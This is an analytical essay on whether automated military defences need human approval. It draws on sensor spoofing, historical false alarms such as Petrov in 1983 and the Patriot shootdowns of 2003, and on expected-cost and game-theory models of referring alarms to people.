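Drones flying in formation can be deceived in a similar way. They may check their GPS by comparing their positions with one another, but if a spoofer shifts every reported position by the same amount, the distances between them stay the same. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) proposes detecting this from the raw signals. A nearby transmitter's distance and angle differ noticeably from drone to drone, which affects the signals' timing and frequency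 in ways that distant satellites would not. The method has so far worked only in simulation. The original attack does not fake these differences, but a more capable attacker might learn to.

### Two sensors with one weakness

Suppose an adversary can deceive each of two sensors with probability 0.1. If the two are independent, the probability of deceiving both is

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

If they share a weakness, it may be as high as 0.1, in which case the second sensor adds no protection. Between these extremes,

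P(both deceived) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability for each sensor and ρ is the correlation between the two deceptions. A correlation of only 0.1 nearly doubles the probability, to 0.019. A correlation of 0.5 raises it to 0.055.

The difference grows if the adversary can keep trying. Over 20 separate attempts, the chance of deceiving both sensors at least once is about 18% if they are independent and 88% if they share the weakness completely. Both figures assume the defender learns nothing from the failed attempts.

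Different kinds of sensor can share weaknesses that are easy to overlook. A radar and an acoustic sensor, for example, may both take the time from GPS. Kassas points out in *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* that a spoofed signal can falsify time as well as position. The system may then match the two sensors' reports wrongly. Kassas also explains how a false GPS position passes through AIS to nearby ships, shore authorities, insurers and tracking services. A port, a neighbouring ship and a tracking website could therefore all appear to confirm a position that came from one deceived receiver. He recommends navigating by other radio signals as a backup, which would help as long as the spoofing transmitter could not imitate them too.

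### Is it easier to fake a threat or to hide one?

A simple rule for combining two sensors can protect well against fake threats or against hidden ones, but not both. In the next table, the adversary has a 10% chance of making each sensor report a threat that is not there, and a 10% chance of making each sensor miss a real one.

| Rule for responding | Faked threat triggers a response | Hidden threat gets no response |
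|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough (independent) | 19% | 1% |
| Both must agree (independent) | 1% | 19% |
| Either rule (fully shared weakness) | 10% | 10% |

The right choice of rule depends on whether a false response or a missed threat would do more harm.

When a target sends out the signal itself, hiding is usually easier than faking. A ship can disappear from AIS by switching off its transmitter. The National Interest's *Dozens of NATO Warship Positions Near Russia Being Faked, But Why?* notes that warships were known to do this, but that nobody had previously spotted faked transmissions. Hunt reports that some tankers also vanished from AIS during the Iran war.

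On radar, an attacker may be easier to fake than to hide. An aircraft reflects radar pulses whether or not its operator wants it to, so hiding it means jamming the radar, staying outside its coverage or concealing the aircraft among other objects. A foam drone costing a few thousand dollars can fake an attacker. It can also help to hide one, because a defender with too few interceptors may fire them at decoys while the real drones get through.

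Jamming leaves gaps and lost signals that warn the defender something may be happening, whereas good spoofing creates a believable false track and gives no such warning.

A defender who suspects a fake also knows where to look. If radar shows an aircraft at a particular place, a camera or a patrol can check that place, although this sometimes fails, as when cloud hid some of the suspected false warships from satellites. But a hidden threat could be anywhere, so better detection of deception will probably help more against faked threats than against hidden ones.

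### A test that would settle the point

Most field evidence comes from adversaries who were not trying to evade the detector being assessed. The forces that spoofed GPS in the Black Sea or the Gulf, for example, had little reason to care whether researchers would later notice impossible ship tracks. Whether machines can respond without a human check depends on how well they perform against adversaries who are trying to avoid detection.

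A fair test would concern one particular response, such as firing a naval missile. Before it began, the defenders would fix the share of real threats the system may miss and the number of false alarms they will tolerate, because otherwise they could catch every fake by rejecting everything. A separate team of attackers would know how the detector works, see the result of each attempt and change the next one accordingly. They would mix fakes and hidden threats with real threats and ordinary traffic. The same cases would then go to:

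- software with the main sensor only;
- a person reviewing that software on the same display;
- software with an independent second source;
- a person with the same second source.

After each round the defenders could improve their methods, and the attackers would try again.

A test of how often fakes deceive a sensor would have to be large. If 1% of fakes got through, there would still be about a 5% chance that 300 attempts all failed. So 300 failures in a row would be reasonable evidence that fewer than 1% succeed, provided the attempts were really different from each other. Even a 1% success rate might be far too high for a system that fires missiles near airliners.

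If the software with the second source stopped as many fakes as the person with the same source, missed no more real threats, and still did so after several rounds, deception would no longer be a good reason to require human approval of that response. If attackers learned to beat the software but people kept catching their fakes, the case for approval would be much stronger than it is now.

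## What people did when warning systems were wrong

Until someone runs such a test, the best evidence on whether people catch false threats comes from real warnings that were wrong. Officers rejected some of these warnings, but in other cases they fired and killed allies, comrades or airline passengers. The two best-known cases are a Soviet missile alarm in 1983, which an officer rejected, and the American Patriot shootdowns of 2003. The outcomes differed partly because of the operators' judgement, but also because of how long they could wait, what other information they could check and what their approval would trigger.

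### Serpukhov-15, 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the officer in charge at Serpukhov-15, a command centre south of Moscow, shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when its software reported that an early-warning satellite had detected a missile launch in the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more, which raised the warning to "missile attack". Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* puts the total at five launches.

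*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reconstructs Petrov's false alarm from interviews, memoirs and semi-official histories. In this account, the computer sent the alarm automatically to the command post above Petrov's, and it apparently went on through the whole chain to the General Staff, although some retellings say Petrov held it back. Petrov's task was to follow the alarm with an assessment. His crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. They could also see the satellite sensor's image, which did not confirm a launch, and Petrov reported that the alarm was false.

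Apart from the picture, Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm were mostly general. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely, even in a tense autumn, and that a real one would involve far more missiles. He also knew that the satellite system, which had formally entered service only nine months earlier, produced false alarms. He later told an interviewer, "I had a funny feeling in my gut" (quoted in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, Peace Magazine, 2000).

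According to Physics Today, the ground radars showed nothing unusual either. Petrov probably could not infer much from this when he made his report, because the radars would also have shown nothing at that stage of a real attack. A satellite can detect a launch within minutes, but a missile from the American interior rises above the horizon of Russia's ground radars only tens of minutes later (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*).

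A high-level commission reportedly found that the software had misprocessed a signal in difficult lighting. If so, the picture was a useful check because it bypassed the software, even though it came from the same satellite. It would have been much less useful if someone had deceived the sensor itself.

How much depended on Petrov? Podvig describes what had to happen before the Soviet Union would launch:

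1. The command posts of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces passed an alarm to the General Staff, normally with their own assessments.
2. The duty officer at the General Staff called the political and military leaders.
3. If the leaders agreed, they sent a "preliminary command". This made it physically possible to transmit a launch order but launched nothing.
4. The General Staff waited for confirmation, normally in the form of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
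5. The leaders could then order a launch or decide against it.

Petrov's report was part of the first step. Podvig finds no evidence that any of Petrov's superiors was ready to treat the alarm as real, and thinks they would probably have recognised it as false without him. He thinks that at worst the leaders would have sent the preliminary command, which Chatham House also names as the possible consequence. The popular story that one officer prevented a nuclear war is therefore probably exaggerated.

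The preliminary command would still have removed a physical barrier to launching and authorised a reserve command post to order a launch under the conditions that Perimeter checks for. Podvig's reassurance about the higher command posts rests largely on a lack of evidence to the contrary, and he says himself that Soviet documents about accidents are virtually nonexistent.

### Launch on warning

Petrov's judgement would have mattered far more if the Soviet Union had relied on launch on warning. Under that policy, a country fires its nuclear missiles when sensors report an incoming attack, before any weapon has exploded. This lets the country launch its missiles before the enemy can destroy them, but its leaders must decide from sensor reports alone.

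Soviet planners considered the policy in the late 1960s and rejected it. They expected many of their missiles to survive an attack, because American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most of them in their silos. Soviet radars were also too close to home to give leaders enough time. Under the assumptions in a Soviet document that Podvig cites, only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to retaliate while an attack was still under way, but even then it planned to wait for the first explosions.

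This protected well against deception as well as accidents. Someone who wanted to trick the Soviet Union into launching would have had to fake nuclear explosions on its territory, in addition to satellite or radar data. With launch on warning, deceiving the sensors and the people who interpret their data could be enough.

Russia's published doctrine now leaves more room for the riskier policy of launching on warning. In the 2020 version, Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons after "receipt of reliable data" that ballistic missiles are attacking it or its allies. A 2024 amendment extended this to a massive launch of air and space weapons. Podvig suggests Russia may have written this partly to make attackers less certain of its response, and that the underlying procedures have probably stayed much the same.

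### Checking with a different kind of sensor

In the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers found the mistake by checking the sensor data. In November 1979, leaders examined the raw data from the warning satellites while their missile crews strapped themselves into their chairs. Forden and colleagues report that none of the satellites showed the launches that a training tape had put on the displays. The sensors also showed no launches in June 1980, when a faulty circuit caused the false alarm.

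The Soviet Union had similar accidents. In January 1978 the commander of a radar unit in the Far East was showing the equipment to a visiting party official, and ran the computer in training mode without telling his superiors. An apparent attack from China set off alarms at every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army called off the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact. In March 1979 the unit was using the trajectory of an American missile for calibration, and a computer treated it as real.

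In all four cases, the false data entered the system after the sensors or in place of their data, so people could expose the error by checking the sensors. If an adversary deceives a sensor, its own data is false, and people need another source to expose the error.

Nuclear planners want to confirm an attack with two sensors that rely on different physical effects, an approach they call dual phenomenology. Satellites detect the infrared light from a missile's exhaust, while radars detect the missile itself. Even two sensors of the same type can help if they fail under different conditions. Forden and colleagues think false alarms were part of the reason the Soviet Union added warning satellites in a second type of orbit. Sunlight reflecting off clouds is much less likely to cause false alarms on satellites in two different positions at once.

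On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled an American Trident missile in its speed, its height and the way it shed its parts. It was heading away from Russia, but it crossed the path that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion there could have blinded the radars just before a larger attack. Russia's satellites were monitoring the American missile fields and detected no launches. Forden and colleagues infer that this helped Russian leaders conclude that no such attack was coming.

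The satellites could not see the parts of the Atlantic and Pacific from which American submarines might fire, so their silence ruled out only one kind of attack. The weight that silence deserves depends on how likely the second sensor would be to stay silent during a real attack:

odds of an attack after silence = odds before × P(silence, given an attack) ÷ P(silence, given no attack)

Suppose the second sensor hardly ever raises a false alarm, so the last term is close to 1. If it detects 95% of real attacks, its silence divides the odds of an attack by about twenty. If it covers only half of the places an attack might come from, its silence roughly halves the odds. If it is too early for the sensor to detect anything, as with Petrov's radars, its silence doesn't change the odds.

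A simpler check was available in 1995 because Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice apparently never reached the radar operators. It is uncertain how far the alarm went. Forden and colleagues wrote in 2000 that President Boris Yeltsin took part directly in assessing it. Podvig, who co-wrote that paper, now doubts Yeltsin's claim that he used his nuclear command terminal during the incident, and cites evidence that officials demonstrated it to him the next day.

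### A Tornado becomes a missile

The Patriot crews of 2003 had less time than any of these officers and usually less information. The first shootdown is much better documented than the nuclear alarms. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises an inquiry by a Royal Air Force board that had access to the wreckage, the flight recorder and statements from British and American witnesses.

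The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time (Scharre dates this a day later). A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an Identification Friend or Foe query and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired.

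The crew followed the rules for self-defence. The board traced the mistake to several earlier decisions and failures:

- **Classification.** The software used very broad criteria, based on the many types of anti-radiation missile in the world. A descending Tornado fitted them. The board thought that criteria based on the actual Iraqi threat would have been much tighter.
- **Identification.** The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could send encrypted queries but did not have the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft were using.
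- **Communications.** The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of friendly air traffic.
- **Training.** The crew had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They had practised against generic threats and had little preparation for recognising false alarms.

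The board concluded that if the crew had held fire for longer, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have produced new evidence, as it would have at Serpukhov-15. But if the symbol had been right, the crew could have lost their radar and possibly their lives by waiting.

An approver in this position had little evidence on which to base a decision. The software had already used the missing reply to classify the track, so it was not a second piece of evidence, although it looked like one. A missing reply was also weak evidence, because the encrypted identification system worked badly throughout the war. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed a fault that had shown up in many exercises.

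### A second look that fired a missile

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted someone to check again before each shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until a person returned it to readiness. The psychologist John Hawley, who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) what happened next, on 2 April.

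Interference between radars produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. At the battalion's command post, the officer directing the battle ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer wanted the crews to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired by itself. In the last part of the flight, the interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

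The officer gave the order that allowed the system to fire without realising it, having either forgotten or never known what the order would do. On paper, the standby arrangement still counted as human approval, because nothing could fire until someone acted.

Accounts of this shootdown differ on whether the track the system displayed was the jet. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, and the Defense Science Board both say that the system classified the jet as a ballistic missile. In Hawley's later version, the track was false from the start and the jet happened to be in the interceptor's way. If so, knowing where every friendly aircraft was might not have helped the crew, because the track on the screen was not an aircraft. The full American investigations are secret, and the military took more than 20 months to release its findings on White's death, according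 to Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*.

The Army's board of inquiry concluded that the officer had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight and recommended a reprimand for failing to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

Other people stopped at least one shot, if a press account in the AI Incident Database is accurate. A witness named Riggs describes officers in a command post staring at their screens when a technician from the manufacturer, Raytheon, ran in shouting "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" The technician apparently had information that the officers lacked.

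### Two wrong shots in eleven

American Patriot units engaged 11 targets in the invasion. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were mistakes. Hawley reports that the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre ordered a study of the operators because of this figure. The general described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

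*Machine Failing*, an article on software in military accidents, gives a higher figure of three in twelve because it includes an incident in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot then destroyed the radar with a missile. That was friendly fire, but the Patriot did not shoot, so 18% is the better measure of wrong shots. With only 11 engagements, that figure is very imprecise. If each engagement were an independent trial, the data would be compatible with a long-run error rate anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

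The same two mistakes were rare relative to the amount of friendly traffic. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of enemy missiles and some 41,000 coalition sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. Patriot units shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. To keep mistakes to 1% of engagements with so few real targets, they would have needed to make no more than about one mistake per 450,000 sorties.

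Given these odds, a missing identification reply should also have counted for little. Even if 95% of friendly flights had answered correctly, the remaining 5% would have been about 2,000 flights, more than 200 for each enemy missile. Nearly all of the evidence that an object that did not reply was hostile had to come from its flight path, and the criteria for that were very broad.

Trusting the system also had benefits. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and no Iraqi missile that Patriot engaged caused damage or casualties. *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, in Arms Control Today, cites a military spokesperson who said that units did not fire at six other Iraqi missiles because of where they were predicted to land. If crews had questioned every track, they might have spared the two jets but stopped fewer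 missiles.

The Board recommended giving operators more control, with software, displays and training to support it. It thought the largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks, which never came. Hawley is less hopeful, and considers it unreasonable to expect people to supervise such a system reliably. He says that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. He had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, and found that later tests had shown the classification errors but had little effect on training. The Army has since taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

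The Air Force's immediate response in 2003 was to take away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved. Patriots shot down no more aircraft during the invasion. Hawley notes that the approval process was often too slow for ballistic missiles, but luckily no more came.

### When the equipment was right

People can also misinterpret correct sensor data as a threat. Before the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, the ship's Aegis system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacker might. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar.

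The official investigation established that the data were correct, but people still dispute why the crew misread them. Investigators blamed stress and "scenario fulfilment", meaning that the crew expected an attack and fitted the evidence to it. *Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on the design. The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitudes in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer on the project, says he argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s.

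A third explanation is that Aegis may have automatically given the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. When somebody asked about the old number, the answer would then have described an aircraft that really was descending. This is a reconstruction by a naval officer, Kristen Ann Dotterway, not an official finding. If it is right, the crew did look for more evidence but received it about the wrong aircraft.

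The Vincennes case weakens the idea that human authorisation only filters out false threats, because the crew introduced one. The altitude data alone would have been a reason to hold fire, though nobody can say what a fully automatic Aegis would have done with all the other data.

### Incidents since 2024

The Gettysburg's attack on friendly jets in December 2024 closely resembles the Tornado case. In both cases, equipment had failed without the crew's knowledge, so a missing identification reply was weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile.

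Much less is certain about the three American F-15Es lost over Kuwait in March 2026. US Central Command's early assessment describes an "apparent" friendly fire incident but does not establish whether software, identification equipment or human judgement failed first.

According to news reports, American forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in 2026. The error in this case arose in an analyst's AI-assisted report, not in a radar or satellite. A boarding takes far longer to prepare than a missile shot, which gives someone time to trace the claim to its source.

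### The cases compared

In the table, the cost of waiting is what a delay might have cost if the threat had been real.

| Case | Time available | Independent source | Cost of waiting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 1979 and 1980 | Minutes | Yes, the sensors' own data | Loss of missiles on the ground | Officers rejected the alarms |
| Serpukhov-15, 1983 | Minutes | Partial: satellite picture at once, radars later | Low, since plans allowed for absorbing a first strike | Petrov rejected the alarm |
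| USS Vincennes, 1988 | About 4 minutes | Correct altitude data, which the crew misread | Possible air attack on the ship | 290 people killed |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | About 10 minutes of tracking | Partial: satellites over land-based missiles only | Possible blinding of radars before an attack | No retaliation |
| Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | No working identification, poor communications | Possible loss of the battery | Two people killed |
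| F/A-18, 2003 | Short, exact time unclear | None before firing | Possible missile strike | One person killed |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Short, exact time unclear | Identification and data link unreliable | Possible missile strike on the ship | One jet lost, a second narrowly missed |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Three jets lost |
| Chinese cargo ship, 2026 | Longer than in the other cases, exact time unclear | Unclear | Probably a delayed or missed inspection | Forces prepared to board |

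In the nuclear cases, officers had another source to consult, and several more people had to agree before anyone could launch. The crews who shot down aircraft had a minute or a few minutes, and their approval led directly to a shot. This pattern supports the view that independent evidence and time matter more than the presence of a person. The comparison is loose, though, because the two groups differ in other ways. Officers facing a nuclear alarm also know that a mistake could kill millions and that a surprise attack in peacetime is very unlikely.

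Distrust of the equipment helped too. Podvig says Soviet operators regarded their warning system as unreliable and tended to treat strange signals as malfunctions. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed. Patriot crews had learned to trust their system, which fits the experiments on automation bias. But distrust also makes people slower to accept a real warning. Petrov believed an attack would involve many missiles, so he could have dismissed a real attack with only a few.

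### Gaps in the record

These cases cannot show how often people catch false threats, because missing cases bias the air defence and nuclear records in opposite directions. The public usually never learns that an air defence crew correctly ignored a false track, but shooting down a friendly jet leaves wreckage and leads to an inquiry. Air defence operators may therefore be better at catching false threats than their record suggests. The known cases involving nuclear warnings are nearly all successes. A failure might have left nobody alive to write about it, and people are more likely to remember averted disasters that have a hero.

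The successes are also few. Hart and Goldwater list four serious American alarms in 1979 and 1980, and Podvig describes four Soviet or Russian ones between 1978 and 1995. None of the eight led to a launch. If each had carried a 31% chance of disaster, the chance of getting through all eight would still have been about 5%. The real risk was almost certainly far lower, but the evidence for that is what historians know about the procedures, because eight cases are too few to prove it.

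Official inquiries tend to concentrate on the crew, whose actions are easiest to reconstruct. *Machine Failing* points out that the 153-page investigation report on the Vincennes refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis.

Investigators attribute these warnings to faults, misreadings and harmless objects, and none of the cases involved a proven attempt by an adversary to provoke a response. The false tracks over Iraq in 2003 come closest to what an adversary attempting such a deception would want to create. *Machine Failing* explains that Patriot radars working close together could produce them by following the same aircraft. The tracks looked enough like ballistic missiles to pass the software's checks, and on 2 April one also got past the second look that commanders had introduced after the loss of the Tornado.

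## When waiting for a person costs more than acting on a false alarm

In 2003, the Air Force made Patriot batteries wait for its controllers' approval, accepting more risk from missiles to reduce the risk to its own aircraft. Whether such a trade makes sense depends on how often alarms are real, how much harm each kind of mistake does, and how well the approver tells real alarms from false ones. A small model shows how these factors combine.

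### Three choices and their costs

Suppose a system has just raised an alarm. The defender can let the system act at once, refer the alarm to a person, or hold fire. The costs depend on five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the alarm is real.
- *L* is the loss from a real threat that nobody stops.
- *F* is the loss from a response to a false alarm.
- *d* is the chance that referral lets a real threat through, because the person answers too late, is out of contact or wrongly refuses.
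- *m* is the chance that the person approves a response to a false alarm.

If an immediate response always stops a real threat, the average costs per alarm are:

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Act at once | (1 − *p*)*F* |
| Refer to a person | *pdL* + (1 − *p*)*mF* |
| Hold fire | *pL* |

Referring is cheaper than acting when

*pdL* + (1 − *p*)*mF* < (1 − *p*)*F*

Collecting the terms in *F* on the right and dividing by (1 − *p*)*dL* gives

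*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) < (1 − *m*)*F* ÷ (*dL*)

The left side is the odds that the alarm is real. By the same steps, referring is cheaper than holding fire when

*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) > *mF* ÷ ((1 − *d*)*L*)

Referral is therefore the cheapest choice only in a middle band of odds. Above the band the system should act at once, and below it the alarms are so rarely real that the defender should hold fire. The band exists only if *m* ÷ (1 − *d*) is smaller than (1 − *m*) ÷ *d*, which simplifies to

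*m* + *d* < 1

This test of an approver is useful because it doesn't depend on the stakes or on how common threats are. An approver who tosses a coin scores exactly 1. One who lets half of the real threats through and approves 60% of the false alarms fails the test, and the defender would do better without an approver.

Machine-learning researchers study nearly the same choice under the name "learning to defer". *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds a penalty for consulting an expert and another for giving that expert extra information. It also notes that the same source may correct one expert's mistake but add little to another's judgement. Here, *d* and *m* describe a person with particular evidence, so their values for the same officer can differ considerably between two consoles.

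### How likely an alarm is to be real

The odds that an alarm is real are the number of true alarms divided by the number of false ones:

odds = (threats × detection rate) ÷ (harmless objects × false alarm rate + fakes that raise an alarm)

Harmless objects usually outnumber threats so heavily that the share of alarms that are real depends far more on the false alarm rate than on the detection rate. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small computer network that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from two break-ins. If a detector catches every break-in and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are real. Reducing the detection rate to 70% lowers this only to 58%. If the detector instead flags one harmless record in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms are real, and Axelsson expects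 that nobody will care when one goes off.

He adds old advice for burglars, which he traces to a 1948 source, to tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

When threats are rare, acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring every alarm makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for this situation. A defender might also wait for another sensor reading rather than for a person. The same costs would apply, with *d* and *m* describing the extra reading instead of the approver.

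### A worked example

This example is illustrative, but its counts of threats and flights match those of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A system observes 9 threats and 41,000 harmless flights. It detects 99% of the threats and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of the flights, so it produces about 9 true alarms and 41 false ones, and *p* is about 0.18. An unstopped threat does ten times as much harm as a false response (*L* = 10*F*). Referral lets half of the threats through (*d* = 0.5), and the approver approves one false alarm in ten (*m* = 0.1).

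Acting at once costs 0.82*F* per alarm, referring costs 0.97*F* and holding fire costs 1.79*F*. So the system should act without waiting, even though more than four in five of its alarms are false. The margin is small, though, and referring would cost less if the approver let through fewer than about 41% of the real threats, or if an unstopped threat cost less than about 8.3 times as much as a false response.

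The example should not be taken as a verdict on the Patriot crews, because the answer depends heavily on which events count as alarms, and anyone who uses such a model has to settle that first. The Defense Science Board noted that with about 60 Patriot units in the field, the possible sightings of friendly aircraft ran into the millions. A million chances of a 0.1% error would produce 1,000 false alarms, and holding fire would then have the lowest expected loss even with no adversary around (though several units would also have seen each real missile). But Patriot units fired at only two friendly aircraft, so the rate of serious errors per flight was far below 0.1%. Using the record of nine correct engagements and two wrong ones, *p* would be 0.82, and the expected loss would be 0.18*F* for acting at once and 4.1*F* for referring.

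The US Army has since split its rule by type of target. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, Patriot crews may now engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, but typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically. The split fits the model because a crew has less time against a ballistic missile, which raises *d*, and few friendly objects fly like one, which raises *p*. But the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. If a system makes this mistake, or an adversary causes it, the aircraft also falls under the rule with less human involvement.

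A defender can also reduce what is at stake. Larry Lewis, who wrote a 2019 report on military AI for the Center for Naval Analyses, recommends "tactical patience", or letting a machine take more risk while it gets a better look at the possible threat. This doesn't help a ship with 300 people aboard, but if the threat endangers only an uncrewed machine, *L* may be no larger than *F*. With *L* equal to *F*, the expected loss in the example would be 0.17*F* from referring and 0.82*F* from acting at once.

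### Flooding the system with false alarms

If an adversary adds 100 fakes that each raise an alarm, the 9 real alarms are then among about 150, and *p* falls to 0.06.

| Situation | Act at once | Refer | Hold fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fakes | **0.82*F*** | 0.97*F* | 1.79*F* |
| 100 fakes, approver copes | 0.94*F* | **0.39*F*** | 0.59*F* |
| 100 fakes, approver overwhelmed (*d* = 1) | 0.94*F* | 0.69*F* | **0.59*F*** |
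| 100 fakes, approver has only the same display | 0.94*F* | 0.92*F* | **0.59*F*** |

If the approver can cope with the extra alarms, the defender should start referring alarms once there are at least nine fakes. This is the scenario most favourable to requiring approval. Losses per alarm are lower than before only because there are more alarms. The defender's total losses rise from 41*F* to 59*F* with referral, and to 141*F* if the system keeps acting by itself.

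If the flood of fakes overwhelms the approver, every real threat gets through before the approver answers. Holding fire then does less harm than acting at once or referring alarms to the approver, who still authorises some responses to false alarms but stops no real threats. The adversary has in effect switched off the defence without damaging it, and 49 fakes would have been enough.

The last row assumes that the approver is not overloaded and still rejects nine in ten accidental false alarms but, seeing only the software's display, approves 90 of the 100 fakes. The average *m* is then 0.67 and *d* is 0.5, so this approver fails the test of *m* + *d* < 1.

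*RADAMS* (2021), a study of attacks that use feints to exhaust security staff, gives some support for treating *d* as rising with the number of alarms. It describes operators who abandon an unfinished inspection when a new alert arrives, which leaves some real attacks and some feints unresolved. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) argues that chronic overload makes operators either stop looking at the display or approve whatever it recommends. If they stop looking, *d* is 1 and *m* is 0, which amounts to holding fire. If they approve everything, *d* is 0 and *m* is 1, which amounts to acting at once. In both cases *d* and *m* add up to 1, and the approver adds nothing.

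In *Two Can Play That Game*, Shah, Sinha and colleagues (2018) simulated a flood of alerts in a model of a real computer security centre. About 1,919 alerts arrived each hour, and the analysts could inspect 1,920. The defender could call in extra analysts for up to 28,800 more inspections over two weeks, and an attacker who knew the size of the backlog could send extra alerts.

When the attacker had as many extra alerts as the defender had extra inspections, and had to spread them over the days, the average wait never exceeded two hours. When the attacker had 10% more alerts than that, the wait exceeded four hours, which the centre considers unacceptable, in 22% of all hours.

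The attacker could also win by exploiting the rule that the defender had to call in extra analysts in blocks of 60 inspections. The attacker sent alerts in batches of 30, so each batch drew a larger response than it needed. The defender eventually ran out of extra analysts, and waits were unacceptable in 12% of hours. Training the defender's software against this trick largely fixed the problem. These simulations model office work that can tolerate an hour's delay, and a missile crew can't wait that long.

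### What the averages leave out

The model treats *F* as constant, but a false response can provoke a real one from another country. If a mistaken shot starts a war, the loss has no obvious upper limit. *F* also grows as interceptors run out, which is one reason to cap automatic responses. Both *F* and *L* change when the warning is of a nuclear attack. Launching does not stop the missiles already on their way, so *L* covers only the lost ability to retaliate, while *F* is the loss from starting a nuclear war. If *F* equalled *L* and the approver were the same as before, the alarm would need at least a 64% chance of being real for acting at once to have a lower expected loss than referring it to the approver.

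Averages also leave out the danger of a shared flaw, which Scharre stresses. In the model, 41 false alarms in one hour do as much harm as 41 spread over a month. Clustering does help the defender in one way, because a crew that finds one alarm in a sudden burst to be false has good reason to doubt the others.

The model counts a death the same whether or not a person decided on it. Someone who objects to this on grounds of accountability could add a penalty *A* to every response that nobody approved. In the example without fakes, referral becomes the model's best option once *A* exceeds about 0.15*F*. Those who believe a person must decide on every killing will refuse to give *A* any value. But it's doubtful that a click by an uninformed approver would remove the penalty. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), which concerns the security of AI agents, warns that oversight without adequate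 evidence becomes "an accountability ritual rather than a security mechanism".

### An attacker who knows the rule

The model's most serious omission is that it takes *p* as given, whereas an adversary can choose it. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) explains that checking data becomes a game once someone with something to hide can manipulate them.

A short game shows the difference this makes. The attacker sends either a real threat or a fake that raises an alarm. The defender can't tell which it is, and either lets the system act or refers the alarm to a person. The table gives the defender's loss, using the same numbers as before.

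| | Real threat | Fake |
|---|---|---|
| System acts at once | 0 | *F* |
| Defender refers the alarm | *dL* = 5*F* | *mF* = 0.1*F* |

If the system always acts, the attacker sends fakes. If the defender always refers, the attacker sends real threats. Any fixed rule gives the attacker an easy choice, so the defender does best by being unpredictable. Suppose the defender refers a share *r* of alarms. The average loss is 5*rF* from a real threat and (1 − 0.9*r*)*F* from a fake. These are equal when

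*r* = *F* ÷ (*dL* + (1 − *m*)*F*) = 1 ÷ 5.9 ≈ 0.17

The defender then loses 0.85*F* per alarm whatever the attacker does. The attacker's best mix contains about 15% real threats, which is the *p* at which acting and referring give the same expected loss. A commander who took *p* from past records would be relying on a number the attacker could change the next day.

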